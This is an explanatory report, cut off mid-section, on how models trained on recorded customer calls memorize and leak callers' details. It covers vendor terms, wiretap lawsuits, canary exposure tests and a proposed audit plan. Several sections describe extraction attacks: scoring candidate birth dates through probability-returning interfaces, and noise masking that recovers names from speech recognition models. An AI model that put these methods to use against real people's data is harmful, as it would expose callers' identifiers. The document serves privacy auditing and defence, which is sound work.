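# Memorization and leakage in models trained on recorded customer calls

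## How recorded calls become training data

Businesses record customer calls, usually to settle disputes or check on their staff. The recordings also serve as training data for machine-learning models. Some of these models turn speech into text, some suggest replies to human agents, and some answer calls themselves. A model can retain pieces of individual calls, which researchers call memorization. A stranger may then be able to extract those pieces, which researchers call leakage.

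Customers have little say in whether recordings of their calls become training data. When a business passes recordings of its callers to a different organisation that trains a model on them, the recordings are *third-party recordings*. The *caller*, the customer on the line, usually has a contract with the business but none with the *trainer*, the organisation that trains the model.

Trainers publish very little about memorization in real call-centre models. Most measurements come from audiobooks, public benchmarks and made-up records, so anyone deciding whether to release such a model, or whether to believe a supplier's promise that it does not leak, must rely on indirect evidence. How well those measurements apply to calls depends on how the trainer built the model, and above all on what it was trained to predict.

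### One call, from the bank to the training set

In an invented call, Ruth Calloway phones her bank because a $312 payment to her dentist has gone out twice. The agent asks for her full name, date of birth and account number, and she gives them: Ruth Calloway, 14 March 1962, 40718263. The agent reads the account number back to her, finds the duplicate payment and reverses it.

A vendor runs the bank's telephone software, and the audio of both speakers streams to the vendor's servers while they talk. A speech recognition model there turns the audio into a transcript. A second model suggests replies on the agent's screen, and a third drafts a note for the bank's files when Ruth hangs up. The vendor now holds the recording, the transcript, the agent's replies, the note, and a form with fields for name, date of birth, account number, reason for calling and outcome.

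The bank pays for these files. But if the contract lets the vendor use them to improve its own products, an engineer can copy them into a training set without anyone telling Ruth. The engineer may first run software that removes names and numbers, but it misses some of them.

### What the trainer asks the model to predict

A training example has two parts. The *input* is what the trainer gives the model, and the *target* is what the trainer wants the model to predict from it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the target becomes more probable. For a model that writes text piece by piece, training drives down this quantity:

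loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, the y's are the successive tokens of the target (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and p is the probability that the model gives each token in turn. The sum has no term for predicting x, so each pass over the data directly rewards the model for producing Ruth's account number only if the number is in the target. Experiments with planted secrets have found that whether a secret is in the input or the target largely determines whether a model memorizes it.

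Ruth's one call can yield at least four sorts of training example.

| Training example | Input | Target | Where her account number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio with transcript | The recording | The written words | Audible in the input, written out in the target |
| Audio alone, for pretraining | The recording with short stretches hidden | The hidden stretches | In the target whenever a hidden stretch covers it |
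| Conversation history with agent's reply | Everything said before the reply | The agent's reply | In the input once she has said it; in the target when the agent reads it back |
| Conversation with summary or form fields | The transcript or the audio | The summary, or the completed fields | In both if the form has a field for it; a summary may leave it out |

A model may not memorize a number in its training target if it has an easier way to predict it. When it trains on audio with transcripts, it can get the digits from the audio, so memorizing what was said helps little unless the line is bad or the word is rare. Both may be true of a surname like Calloway spoken over a poor mobile connection. Pretraining on audio alone removes this easier way, because the model has to predict the hidden parts of a recording from the surrounding sound, which doesn't reveal the digits of an account number.

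Suppose the agent speaks thirty times in a call and the trainer makes one example of each reply. If Ruth gives her number just before the fifth reply and the agent reads it back in that reply, the number is in the input of twenty-six examples and the target of one. In that one, the model can copy the number from the line above. But if the agent reads the number off the bank's screen before Ruth has said it, the history does not contain it, and the model can only guess or remember it. Some trainers also count the caller's words towards the loss, as well as the agent's, to get more training out of each recording. The sentence in which Ruth gives her number then becomes a target, with nothing earlier in the call to copy from. A buyer should ask early whether the trainer does this.

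A model trained to fill in forms from call transcripts must output the caller's details, which it can normally copy from the transcript. But if the vendor removes identifiers from the transcripts and forgets to remove them from the forms, the model may be trained to produce an account number that is no longer in its input, which it can only get right by memorizing it.

One recording can be used in training more than once. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an audio language model, which takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. An encoder turns the sound into numbers, a projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can process, and the language model produces the answer. A trainer could use Ruth's audio to pretrain the encoder and her transcript to fine-tune the language model, and each part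 could retain some of her call. The model might also leak information about her voice, since the survey lists leakage of biometric information among the weaknesses of these models. It also finds that research on attacking the models is well ahead of research on defending them.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Ruth's name, date of birth and account number are *personal identifiers*, details that point to a person. A model has *memorized* such a detail when it retains it and could not have worked it out from the rest of the training data. General patterns don't count as memorization. After thousands of bank calls, a model will learn to ask for a date of birth soon after a name and to predict eight-digit account numbers for this bank, as the trainer intended. But if the model, given Ruth's name, ranks 40718263 above the rest of the hundred million possible eight-digit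 numbers, no general pattern explains that ranking.

*Extraction* means recovering training content by querying or inspecting the model. *Membership inference* is the more modest task of deciding whether a given record, such as the recording of Ruth's call, was in the training data. A statistical test may detect that a model responds slightly differently to a call from its training set than to a new one, even if the model never reveals a digit spoken in the call.

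Failed extraction is weak evidence of safety. A tester who prompts a model for a week and gets nothing has learned only about those prompts, and an account number may still be in the weights for someone with a better method to extract. A correct answer can also mislead. About one guess in twelve hits Ruth's birth month, and eighty years contain only about 29,000 possible birth dates, so a model that produces a few right dates in thousands of attempts may just be lucky. A full account number is much harder to guess, so a correct one is stronger evidence of memorization.

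Ruth's details can also leak without memorization. A thief could copy the vendor's stored recordings. A bot could also repeat something in its *context*, the text available to the model while it answers, if a software fault puts Ruth's transcript into another customer's session. To isolate leakage from the weights, a tester opens a new session with no transcript, customer database or search tool connected. If the model still produces Ruth's number, and the tester did not supply it, the weights are the likely source.

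Each way a call can leak needs its own remedy. Encryption and early deletion protect stored recordings, and careful session handling protects the model's context, but none of these measures changes weights already trained on the call. A supplier's promise to delete all audio after thirty days therefore covers only the stored recordings. Whether the law treats the weights themselves as holding Ruth's personal data is also disputed.

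### Who might try, and what they have to work with

An ordinary user has text-only access, the weakest kind, which means talking to the bank's voice bot or typing into its chat window and seeing the replies. But ordinary users include people who know Ruth. A former husband already has her name and date of birth, so he can put both in his prompt and ask for the rest. Her account number would be far more useful to him than a birth date he already knows.

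Another client of the same vendor, such as an insurer, may reach the same model through a programming interface. Its staff can send thousands of requests, in audio as well as text, and they know which security question comes first in such calls and what the agent's script sounds like. Ruth may also be one of their customers. Some interfaces return the probability of each token as well as the text. An attacker who sees only text has to wait for the model to print the right birth date. If the interface scores text that he supplies, he can test all 29,000 candidate dates and see which one the model ranks highest, even if the model would never print it. Many interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, which gives the attacker less information.

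Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this without limits or logs. That might be a client who runs the model on its own machines, a vendor employee, a thief, or the general public if the trainer releases the model openly. They can compute the probability of any string, inspect the model's internal state as it runs, and bypass any filter the vendor placed between the model and its users.

Ruth may also want to know whether the trainer used her call, which is a question of membership. She has the right answers and remembers roughly when she rang, but she probably has no copy of the recording and no access to the model except through the bank's own bot, so she would struggle to find out by herself.

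Anyone who claims that a model does not leak needs to specify what kind of attacker they mean. A supplier who tried a few hundred text prompts has tested only for leakage to an ordinary user who knows little.

### Vendors' terms

Vendors' own statements are the best public evidence that they train on client recordings. The motive is clear. ZwillGen (2026), a law firm that handles privacy cases, points out that the easiest data for an AI company to get is whatever already flows through its product, including customer calls.

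ConverseNow, which sells restaurants an automated phone order-taker, has been the most open about training on customer calls. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the plaintiff's quotations from the company's website and privacy policy. ConverseNow wrote that it handled millions of live conversations a month and that because of them its "self-learning system evolves even faster every day". Its policy allows it to use the information to improve its products and advertisements. Human agents who step in on complicated orders also help the system learn to handle similar ones, so a person may well be supplying the training target.

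The same order describes a 2024 case about calls to the bank Capital One, which used Amazon's call-centre service, Amazon Connect. The plaintiff quoted service terms that let Amazon use the content of communications to develop machine-learning technology for itself and its affiliates. Google's terms for its call-centre product let it use call data for its own purposes if the business client gives permission, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). The caller's permission is not required, which the original plaintiff complained about, according to Law360's *Google AI Accused Of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2023).

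ConverseNow described learning that was already under way, whereas the Amazon and Google terms grant a right that the companies may never use. "Improving" a service can mean anything from counting how many callers hang up to training a dialogue model on every word of Ruth's call. A buyer needs the supplier to say which models trained on client calls, and with which targets.

### The wiretap cases

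American callers have relied on wiretap law, which restricts outsiders from listening in on conversations, to challenge the use of their calls as training data. California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter than the federal Wiretap Act, which generally requires only one party's consent. The main rulings so far have come on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Judges don't examine the model at that stage, and none of these cases shows that a model memorized a call.

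*Ambriz v. Google* began in October 2023, when Misael Ambriz alleged that Google's call-centre software had listened to and transcribed his calls to Verizon without his consent. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2024 because Google was acting as Verizon's agent, according to the docket summary in Law360's *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2023). On 10 February 2025 the court let an amended version go ahead. It considered two tests for whether a software vendor counts as an outsider: the "extension" test requires that the vendor used the data for its own ends, while the "capability" test requires only that it could. The judge chose the capability test, so it did not matter whether Google had trained on any call. ZwillGen explains that the judge inferred from Google's own terms that it could use the data for its own ends. The case is still at the pleading stage. In June 2026 Google moved to dismiss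 a third amended complaint, arguing that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that outside providers record and assist with calls, as MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports.

Eliza Taylor's suit against ConverseNow survived on the same reasoning on 11 August 2025. She had ordered from a Domino's in Delano, California, and given her name, address and card details to what she took to be the restaurant. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that ConverseNow was an outsider because it may use details of the call for its own purposes. Under the order, that capability is enough for a claim of interception, but a separate clause of the statute, on using what one has overheard, requires actual use. A plaintiff who relies on that clause will eventually have to prove that the recording was used, and a sound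 membership test could in principle help. The court also rejected the idea that nobody expects privacy when ordering a pizza. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the name, address and card number were enough to make the call plausibly confidential.

Judge Hernán Vera reached a similar result in November 2025 in a suit over AT&T's customer calls. According to Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025), Vera found it plausible that Invoca, whose software analyses the calls, used them for its own purposes rather than only as AT&T's agent.

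Vendors have fared better under federal law. Megan Lisota sued under the federal Wiretap Act alone over calls to her dental clinic, which used a RingCentral telephone system. On 13 January 2026, in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois agreed that secret listening was enough of an injury to sue over, but dismissed the claim because the Act exempts a communications provider that intercepts calls in the ordinary course of its business. RingCentral sells telephone service with built-in AI transcription and analysis, so listening was part of the service, and Judge Lindsay Jenkins held that training algorithms on the calls was at least "incidental" to it.

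One step in that opinion depends on whether a model can leak its training data. Jenkins decided that Lisota's injury did not resemble the public disclosure of private facts, because improving RingCentral's products was "an entirely internal use" with no alleged risk that anything would reach the public. That reasoning holds if the resulting model retains nothing from the calls or is never used outside the company. It would be much harder to maintain about a model that many clients use and that can reproduce a patient's details, but Lisota had not alleged this. She amended her complaint in February to add that RingCentral trains its own models on patient calls, according to the National Law Review. Jenkins dismissed the case for good on 24 July, as Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* reports.

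Two other rulings from the summer of 2026 had different outcomes, though neither concerns customer calls. In July a California court dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail because the plaintiffs could not identify any personal information that it had accessed, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). A caller who suspects that a model was trained on her call would face much the same difficulty. The Gmail plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. In August Judge Eumi Lee let federal and state wiretap claims proceed against Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026), so federal claims remain possible for some plaintiffs. Even so, Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New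 Ground*, expect new suits to be filed mostly in places with a state statute like California's.

In July 2026, a woman who had called a Chipotle restaurant sued SoundHound, whose voice agent took the call, in a California state court. Bleicher and Landis write that she alleges the company kept her name and card details to improve its AI models, and argues that a notice that the call "will be recorded" did not disclose this.

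*Juarez v. Pegasystems*, filed in Massachusetts on 2 October 2026, is the case closest to Ruth's call. According to Levine (2026), in *Lawsuit*, four U.S. Bank customers allege that Pegasystems' software received both sides of their calls with the bank, transcribed them live, suggested answers to the agent and filled in forms. The customers had discussed account details on those calls. On training, they allege only that Pegasystems is able to use the contents for its AI models. The company had not responded when Levine wrote, nine days after the filing.

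## Planting test secrets to measure memorization

The callers in these lawsuits can allege that a vendor trained on their calls, but they can't measure what the model memorized. Even a trainer would find this hard with only real calls. If a model ranks Ruth's account number near the top, an engineer still has to rule out other explanations, such as every account opened at her branch starting with the same four digits. Engineers therefore plant *canaries*, which are invented records that each contain a randomly drawn secret. Nothing else in the training data can help a model predict the secret, so a model that ranks it above the alternatives has memorized it.

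### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *The Secret Sharer*. An engineer writes a sentence with a blank, such as "My account number is ____", and fills the blank at random to make each canary. The engineer adds some canaries to the training data once and others dozens or thousands of times, to measure how repetition affects memorization, and holds out another set made the same way. The engineer then trains the model with exactly the settings planned for the real one, because those settings affect how much a model memorizes. After training, the engineer computes the model's probability for the planted secret and for every other value that could have filled the blank, and ranks the values by probability.

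Carlini and colleagues tried this on a small language model trained on financial news. They planted "The random number is 281265017" and scored all billion possible nine-digit endings. The planted number came first, and the runner-up differed from it by a single digit. They called their score *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, and log₂(10,000) is 13.29. If the model ranks the planted code first, the exposure is 13.29 bits, the maximum, because log₂(1) is 0. At rank 10 the exposure is 13.29 − 3.32 = 9.97 bits, and at rank 5,000 it is 1 bit. An attacker who tries candidates in the model's order needs half as many guesses for each extra bit.

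A model will put a code it was not trained on at a random place in the list, so half of these codes score 1 bit of exposure or more by chance, and about one in 32 scores 5 bits or more. Engineers therefore plant dozens of canaries and compare medians.

The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates. An exposure of 13.29 is the maximum for a four-digit code, but for a nine-digit number it corresponds to rank 100,000. A buyer therefore needs to know the number of candidates to interpret an exposure quoted by a supplier.

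A model may also rank a secret first and still never print it. After "The random number is", Carlini and colleagues' model gave 0 as the most likely next digit, although the planted number starts with 2.

The same team tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that finishes sentences in emails, using a model trained on the emails of millions of users. The model showed no detectable memorization of a random phrase that occurred about once in a billion sequences. A phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which made it about a thousand times likelier than a random alternative but still far from extractable. These results come from an older type of model trained on a very large dataset. Recent models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples can memorize a secret after seeing only a few copies.

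### Why speech recognition needs unintelligible canaries

A language model can favour a random number only by remembering it, but a speech recognition model can get the words from the audio. A good one will transcribe a recording of random words correctly whether or not it trained on that recording. Planted and unplanted canaries then score almost equally well, and exposure stays low even if the model has memorized every planted one.

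One remedy is to train *reference models*, similar models that did not see the canary, and use them to estimate how hard each recording is. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, a 2022 paper, did this with 320 canaries in LibriSpeech, a dataset of audiobook recordings, and needed 11 reference models. Training that many takes a lot of compute when each model has hundreds of millions of parameters.

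In *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023) found a way to measure memorization in automatic speech recognition (ASR) models with less compute. They fine-tuned two models, with 300 million and 600 million parameters and already pretrained on unlabelled audio, on LibriSpeech for 20,000 steps. Their test secrets, called canaries, were recordings of a synthetic voice reading seven random words. They planted each canary 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, with 20 different canaries at each count, and made 20,000 more recordings that the models never trained on. For each canary, they measured the share of characters the model got wrong and ranked it against the shares for the 20,000 unused recordings, so the maximum exposure was log₂(20,000), or 14.29.

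At normal speed the exposures were low, as expected. The researchers then made the synthetic voice speak four times faster. A model that had never trained on such recordings got nearly every character wrong, so a model that transcribed a fast canary accurately must have memorized it. The 600-million-parameter model almost always reached the maximum exposure for canaries planted 16 times. The 2023 paper shows these exposures only on a graph, but Wang, Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better*, repeated the test on a model of the same size and reported average exposures of 4.8 for a fast canary planted once and 13.2 for one planted eight times. Both papers also report that gradient clipping, which caps the influence of single examples or small groups, removed most of this memorization.

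This test used audiobooks, and it is close to a worst case because callers don't speak at four times normal speed. It also measures what the model retains when the tester plays back the original recording, which a stranger could not do. But call recordings contain speech that a model cannot make out. If static hides a caller's surname and a transcriber copies it from the bank's customer record, the training example pairs an unintelligible sound with the correct name, much as a fast canary does.

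### Codes the model can copy, and codes it cannot

Fast speech forces memorization because the input gives the model nothing it can use. In October 2026, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI tested the same idea on language models in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. They fine-tuned models on examples in which the target always contained a random code. Some inputs showed the code, some had "[redacted]" in its place, and others gave it in an encoded form, such as binary. After training, the researchers hid the code from the input and measured its exposure.

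One of their tasks is close to a call centre's. Banking77 is a public dataset of short written questions from bank customers, each labelled with what the customer wants. The researchers turned 64 of the examples into canaries by adding an invented customer name and a four-digit request reference. In one, Lane Keaton writes that a top-up may have been reverted, and the target is a small form with Keaton's name, the label "top_up_reverted" and the reference 5224. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 10,003 examples, replacing ordinary examples with canaries to keep the total fixed. Fine-tuning on the ordinary examples raised the model's accuracy at labelling new questions from 56% to 93%, so the training run was realistic.

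The table gives the median exposure with the reference hidden at test time. The maximum is 13.29.

| Reference in the training input | Times each canary appeared | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No canaries in training | 0 | 0.98 |
| Visible | 4 | 0.99 |
| Visible | 64 | 1.18 |
| Redacted | 4 | 3.95 |
| Redacted | 8 | 8.90 |
| Redacted | 16 | 13.29 |

After 64 appearances, a code that the model could read in the input was barely more exposed than one it had never seen. A redacted code reached maximum exposure after 16 appearances. When the visible code was swapped for a different one at test time, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time. It had learned to copy whatever code the input contained, without linking Keaton to 5224.

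The same gap appeared in their other tasks. On TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables, Qwen3-14B had a median exposure of 0.87 after a visible code had appeared 512 times, while redacted codes reached the maximum by 32 appearances. In another task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, had to type a reference code shown in a screenshot. Its median exposure was 1.39 after a visible code had appeared 128 times, but it reached the maximum of 14.29 after a redacted code had appeared four times. The researchers did not test audio. The screenshot task is the closest to it, because the model has to read the code from a picture before typing it.

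The input can also contain a code in a form that the model struggles to decode. In another screenshot experiment, the researchers replaced each character with a fruit, using a fixed list that they gave the model. After four appearances, the median exposure was 1.73, close to the 1.23 for a plainly visible code. When each fruit also depended on the character before it, the median rose to 6.87, and the model could rarely work out the code even when shown the fruits. When the code was redacted, the median was 14.29. Exposure therefore depends on whether the model can work out the code from the input. On a phone line, that might depend on the static, the caller's accent or how quickly she reads out the digits.

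In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in a job applicant's "portal number", which followed a hidden rule based on other details in the applicant's file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorized almost nothing. When it was too hard to learn, they memorized which number went with which name.

Identifiers in the input can still leak. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied names that occur only in the input and never in the target. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to write follow-up plans from German hospital summaries, then prompted it with the text just before a patient's name plus the first letter of the name. It completed 91 names correctly, up from 25 before fine-tuning, though each count included only 15 different names. For the largest models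 they tried, fine-tuning did not consistently raise the count. Details that appear only in the input seem to be a smaller risk than details in the target.

### Repetition, timing and the other canaries

Repeating a secret raises its exposure, but no fixed number of copies is safe. Redacted codes reached maximum exposure after 16 appearances on Banking77 and after 32 on TAT-QA with Qwen3-14B. In the real hospital text, how often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more.

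Memorization also depends on the amount of training. Engineers usually stop when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorization kept rising until roughly ten times as many passes over the data. Stopping early removed much of it, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise predictable text. An account number in a form fits that description. Higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the weights at each step) and smaller datasets also increased memorization.

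The point in training when a secret appears also affects how strongly the model memorizes it, and the direction of the effect depends on the learning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each Banking77 canary in the first, middle or last fifth of training. With a constant learning rate, the median exposures were 3.68, 8.74 and 13.29, so the model memorized later copies more strongly. With a schedule that shrinks the learning rate towards zero, the order reversed, and the medians were 8.76, 8.16 and 1.32. By the last fifth, the steps were probably too small for the model to memorize much. The two runs also differed in their peak and total learning rates, so the schedule's shape may not explain the whole difference. *Hubble*, a 2025 suite of language models for studying memorization, shows forgetting directly. Its models' recall of passages planted 256 times peaked once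 they had seen all the copies, then declined as training continued.

Surprisingly, the canaries affected one another's exposure. Banking77 codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.95 when every canary appeared four times. When the researchers trained them alongside canaries that appeared 16, 32 and 64 times, the median for the same four-copy codes rose to 13.29. This also raised the number of canary examples from 256 to 1,856, so the cause is unclear. A more controlled experiment on rewriting emails kept the examples the same and changed only their order. Moving one group of 64 repeated canaries from just after another group to just before it raised the exposure of 86% of the other group, by a median of 4.77 bits.

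Perhaps training on the earlier group makes the model more likely to link a name to a code. If so, thousands of real forms with account numbers could make it more likely to link Ruth's name to her account number. The researchers do not claim to have found the mechanism, and in a single run they saw no such rise when the neighbouring canaries appeared only once each.

In 2018 Carlini and colleagues reported that a canary's exact format made little difference as long as its randomness suited the purpose of the test. The 2026 experiments suggest this was too optimistic, at least for fine-tuning.

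### What this means for Ruth's call

An account number that Ruth says, or that the agent repeats after her, resembles a visible code. The OpenAI results therefore suggest little memorization of it if the audio is clear and the transcript is accurate.

The form and the summary are riskier, because they can contain facts that nobody spoke. For example, the bank's software might recognise Ruth's phone number and fill in a customer number that neither speaker mentions. The agent might mark her as recently bereaved because of an old note on the screen, and the summary might mention a savings account that she never brought up. A model trained to produce the form and summary from the call is in the same position as GPT-OSS-20B with Keaton's redacted reference.

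If Ruth rings three times about the dentist and the trainer makes four passes over the data, the model is trained to predict her customer number twelve times. On Banking77, the planted codes' exposure rose from 8.90 bits at eight appearances to the maximum at sixteen. Her number's exposure might be well below those levels, because her calls would differ in wording while each canary's copies were identical, and a vendor's dataset may be far larger than 10,003 examples, but twelve appearances are still enough to justify a test.

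The OpenAI results also quantify the risk of redacting the transcripts but not the forms. When Ruth's number is in both, it resembles the visible codes, which stayed at around 1 bit. When only the form has it, it resembles the redacted codes, which reached 13.29 bits. Redacting only the transcripts has made memorization far more likely, though the vendor can still truthfully tell the bank that it redacts them.

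The same thing happens if a tool bleeps the digits in the audio but leaves them in the written transcript. It can also happen within one transcript, if the software removes Ruth's number when she says it but misses it when the agent reads it back. A trainer should clean both the input and the target, starting with the target. A number that remains only in the input could still leak, as the hospital names did, but training no longer directly rewards the model for producing it.

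### A canary plan for call recordings

An engineer preparing to train a model on a million examples from bank calls, in three passes, might invent 300 callers, give each an account number that the bank confirms it has never issued, and have a synthetic voice read the calls at telephone quality. The invented calls should resemble the real ones without being bland. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on a company's emails and compared several kinds of canaries, or planted test examples. Slightly odd text written by a language model gave a stronger signal than template sentences full of invented personal details, and usually a stronger one than random tokens.

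The engineer then divides the callers into four groups of 75.

| What the canary imitates | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form filling | The caller says the number | The form contains it |
| A detail from the agent's screen | Nobody says the number | The form contains it |
| Half-finished redaction | The number is masked or bleeped | The form contains it |
| A detail mentioned in passing | The caller says the number | The summary leaves it out |

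If the training loss also includes callers' own words, the test needs a fifth group, in which the target is the sentence where the caller gives the number.

Within each group, 25 callers appear once in the data, 25 appear four times and 25 appear sixteen times. Three passes over the data raise these counts to 3, 12 and 48. Across all groups, this adds up to 2,100 examples, about 0.2% of the data, which should barely affect the model's ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues replaced 6.4% of their data in their main tests to get clear statistics, but advise using fewer canaries in production. Another 300 callers, made in the same way, are left out of training. For a speech recognition model, the engineer adds fast recordings like those of Wang and colleagues.

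The engineer then has to choose which training run to plant the canaries in. Carlini and colleagues trained a separate test model with identical settings. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the test measures the weights that will be released. The released model will then have been trained on some invented customer records, which does no harm if the account numbers belong to nobody. A test on the final run is better evidence for a third-party buyer. Canaries with many copies can raise the exposure of those with few, so a smaller separate run in which every canary has the same number of copies is a useful check. The engineer should spread the copies through training and record the learning-rate schedule.

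After training, the engineer tests each planted number with the number hidden, visible, and replaced by a different one. The hidden test measures memorization, and the other two show whether the model is copying. For hidden numbers, the report should give both exposure and how often the model prints the whole number, since these can differ. In the screenshot experiments, the 32-billion-parameter model ranked 199 of 216 redacted codes first after 16 appearances but printed only 73 of them correctly. Ranking all hundred million eight-digit numbers would be slow, so the engineer can score the true number against 19,999 random alternatives, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did with their long codes. First place then means only that the true number beat those alternatives.

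A high exposure shows that the model links an invented caller to an arbitrary number, so it may do the same with a real caller. It does not show that anyone can extract Ruth's details. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), on models that generate artificial health records, makes this point about its own positive result. The researchers deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, and it strongly preferred the canary assigned to each one. They did not treat this alone as proof that anyone could extract the patients' medical events.

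Their overtrained model is also worth borrowing. If every canary in the final run has an exposure of about 1 bit, the model may have memorized little, or the test may be broken. Training a copy of the model for far too long on a small sample will show which, because a working test should then produce high exposures.

If the test works and still finds nothing, the trainer has good evidence about those kinds of secret, at those counts, with those prompts, but weaker evidence about anything else. Even if the model prints none of the 75 hidden numbers in one group, the true rate for similar numbers could plausibly be as high as one in 25. The model may also retain Ruth's bereavement differently from a random string of digits, and another prompt might succeed where the engineer's failed. Mitchell and colleagues say low measured leakage is necessary but often not enough to regard a model as private.

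A buyer should also ask which kinds of canary the supplier planted. A supplier who used only numbers that the caller says and the form repeats would probably have found no memorization, even if the model could memorize numbers that nobody said. In the TAT-QA experiment, codes of the repeated kind scored only 0.87 bits after 512 appearances.

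## Recovering spoken names from speech recognition models

Wang and colleagues planted fast recordings to measure memorization of invented secrets. To test whether a model outputs real names, researchers use *noise masking*. They overwrite part of a recording with noise or silence, play it to the model, and check whether the transcript contains the missing words.

Suppose a training recording contains the sentence "Mister Soames has Lyme disease". A tester blanks out the surname and submits the rest to the model. The model should leave a gap in the transcript, but if it memorized the recording, it may write "Soames" and identify the patient. The tester must know or guess the rest of the sentence and be able to have it spoken aloud.

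### Filling the gap

Amid, Thakkar and colleagues at Google introduced the attack in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022). The attack requires no access to the model's weights or probabilities, so in principle anyone who can submit audio and read the transcript can try it.

The team trained a speech recognition model from scratch on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, and looked for sentences in which a name follows "mister". They found about 9,600 in the training data and 111 in the test set, which the model was not trained on. Software located each name in the audio, and the researchers overwrote it, along with a tenth of a second on either side. They replaced it with silence in one version and with five other sounds, such as music and café chatter, in the rest. They also had synthetic voices read the same sentences, to imitate an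 attacker who knows the words but has no recording.

The table shows how often the model wrote the true name and how often it wrote any name from its training data, as when it turned "mister soames" into "mister havisham".

| What the tester played | True name / any name, silence | True name / any name, other noises |
|---|---|---|
| Training recording | 11.8% / 55.2% | 7.9% / 52.2% |
| Training sentence, synthetic voice | 1.6% / 32.0% | 2.7% / 46.8% |
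| Unseen recording | 0.9% / 49.1% | 2.3% / 46.4% |
| Unseen sentence, synthetic voice | 1.9% / 35.8% | 2.5% / 47.7% |

Later work correctly quotes the 11.8%, but that figure applies only to silence laid over the original training recordings. On unseen recordings, the model got 0.9% of names right (one of 111). A gap that wide is good evidence that the model memorized particular recordings.

The 55.2% is much weaker evidence, because the model wrote some training name almost as often for recordings outside its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a paper on text models, gives the general rule that reproducing training text shows memorization only if the model reproduces it more often than matched text from outside the training data. Most of the "any name" hits fail that test. They could still reveal something, since an unusual surname in the output suggests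 that somebody with that surname is in the data. With silence, the model produced 457 of the 3,622 names on the researchers' list. But an attacker learns nothing true about a person whose name appears in the wrong sentence, and can't tell which sentences are wrong.

The tests with synthetic voices matter most for judging who could use the attack. With silence, the model recovered 1.6% of names when a synthetic voice read the training sentences and 1.9% when it read unseen ones, so knowing the training sentences gave the tester no visible advantage. Nearly all the extra leakage required the training recording itself.

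The model learned from thousands of examples that a name follows "mister", and it seems to write a likely name when the real one is missing from the audio. To write the correct name, it also seems to need something in the remaining audio, perhaps the speaker's voice or the background noise, that it associates with one training example. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) reports a related effect in audio blurred to hide the words. For names that occurred only in the fine-tuning data, an attacker's model trained on that data recognised 46%, and one not trained on it recognised 13%. For names in both models' training data, the rates were 62% and 60%.

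The length of the gap is also a clue to the missing name. In the main tests, the silence was as long as the name plus the margins. When the researchers instead used a fixed length, from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds, true-name recovery fell from 11.8% to about 6%. With car, café, kitchen or podcast noise and a fixed length of 0.1 seconds, it fell to roughly 1% or less.

A call-centre vendor would want its model to cope with background noise, but training for this made names easier to recover. When the team mixed noisy audio into the training data, average recovery under the five non-silent noises rose from 7.9% to 13.5%. They also trained a model on recordings with one random word silenced and deleted from the transcript. This cut recovery under silence to 0.1% but left it at 11.9% under the other noises, so a supplier that tested only with silence would have concluded that the model was safe.

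### Names the model only ever heard

In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) tested whether training on audio without transcripts is safer, since the model never sees a written name. They pretrained a 600-million-parameter encoder on LibriLight, a large collection of audiobook recordings, by having it predict hidden stretches of sound. The encoder outputs only numbers, so an attacker must first fine-tune it on other recordings to produce transcripts, and can then mask names as before. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder's weights.

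The researchers fine-tuned the model on LibriSpeech, which overlaps with LibriLight, so a name in the model's output might have come from the fine-tuning transcripts. To rule this out, they removed from LibriSpeech every sentence in which a name follows "mister", "miss" or "missus". They then attacked about 1,000 recordings that the encoder was trained on only as audio.

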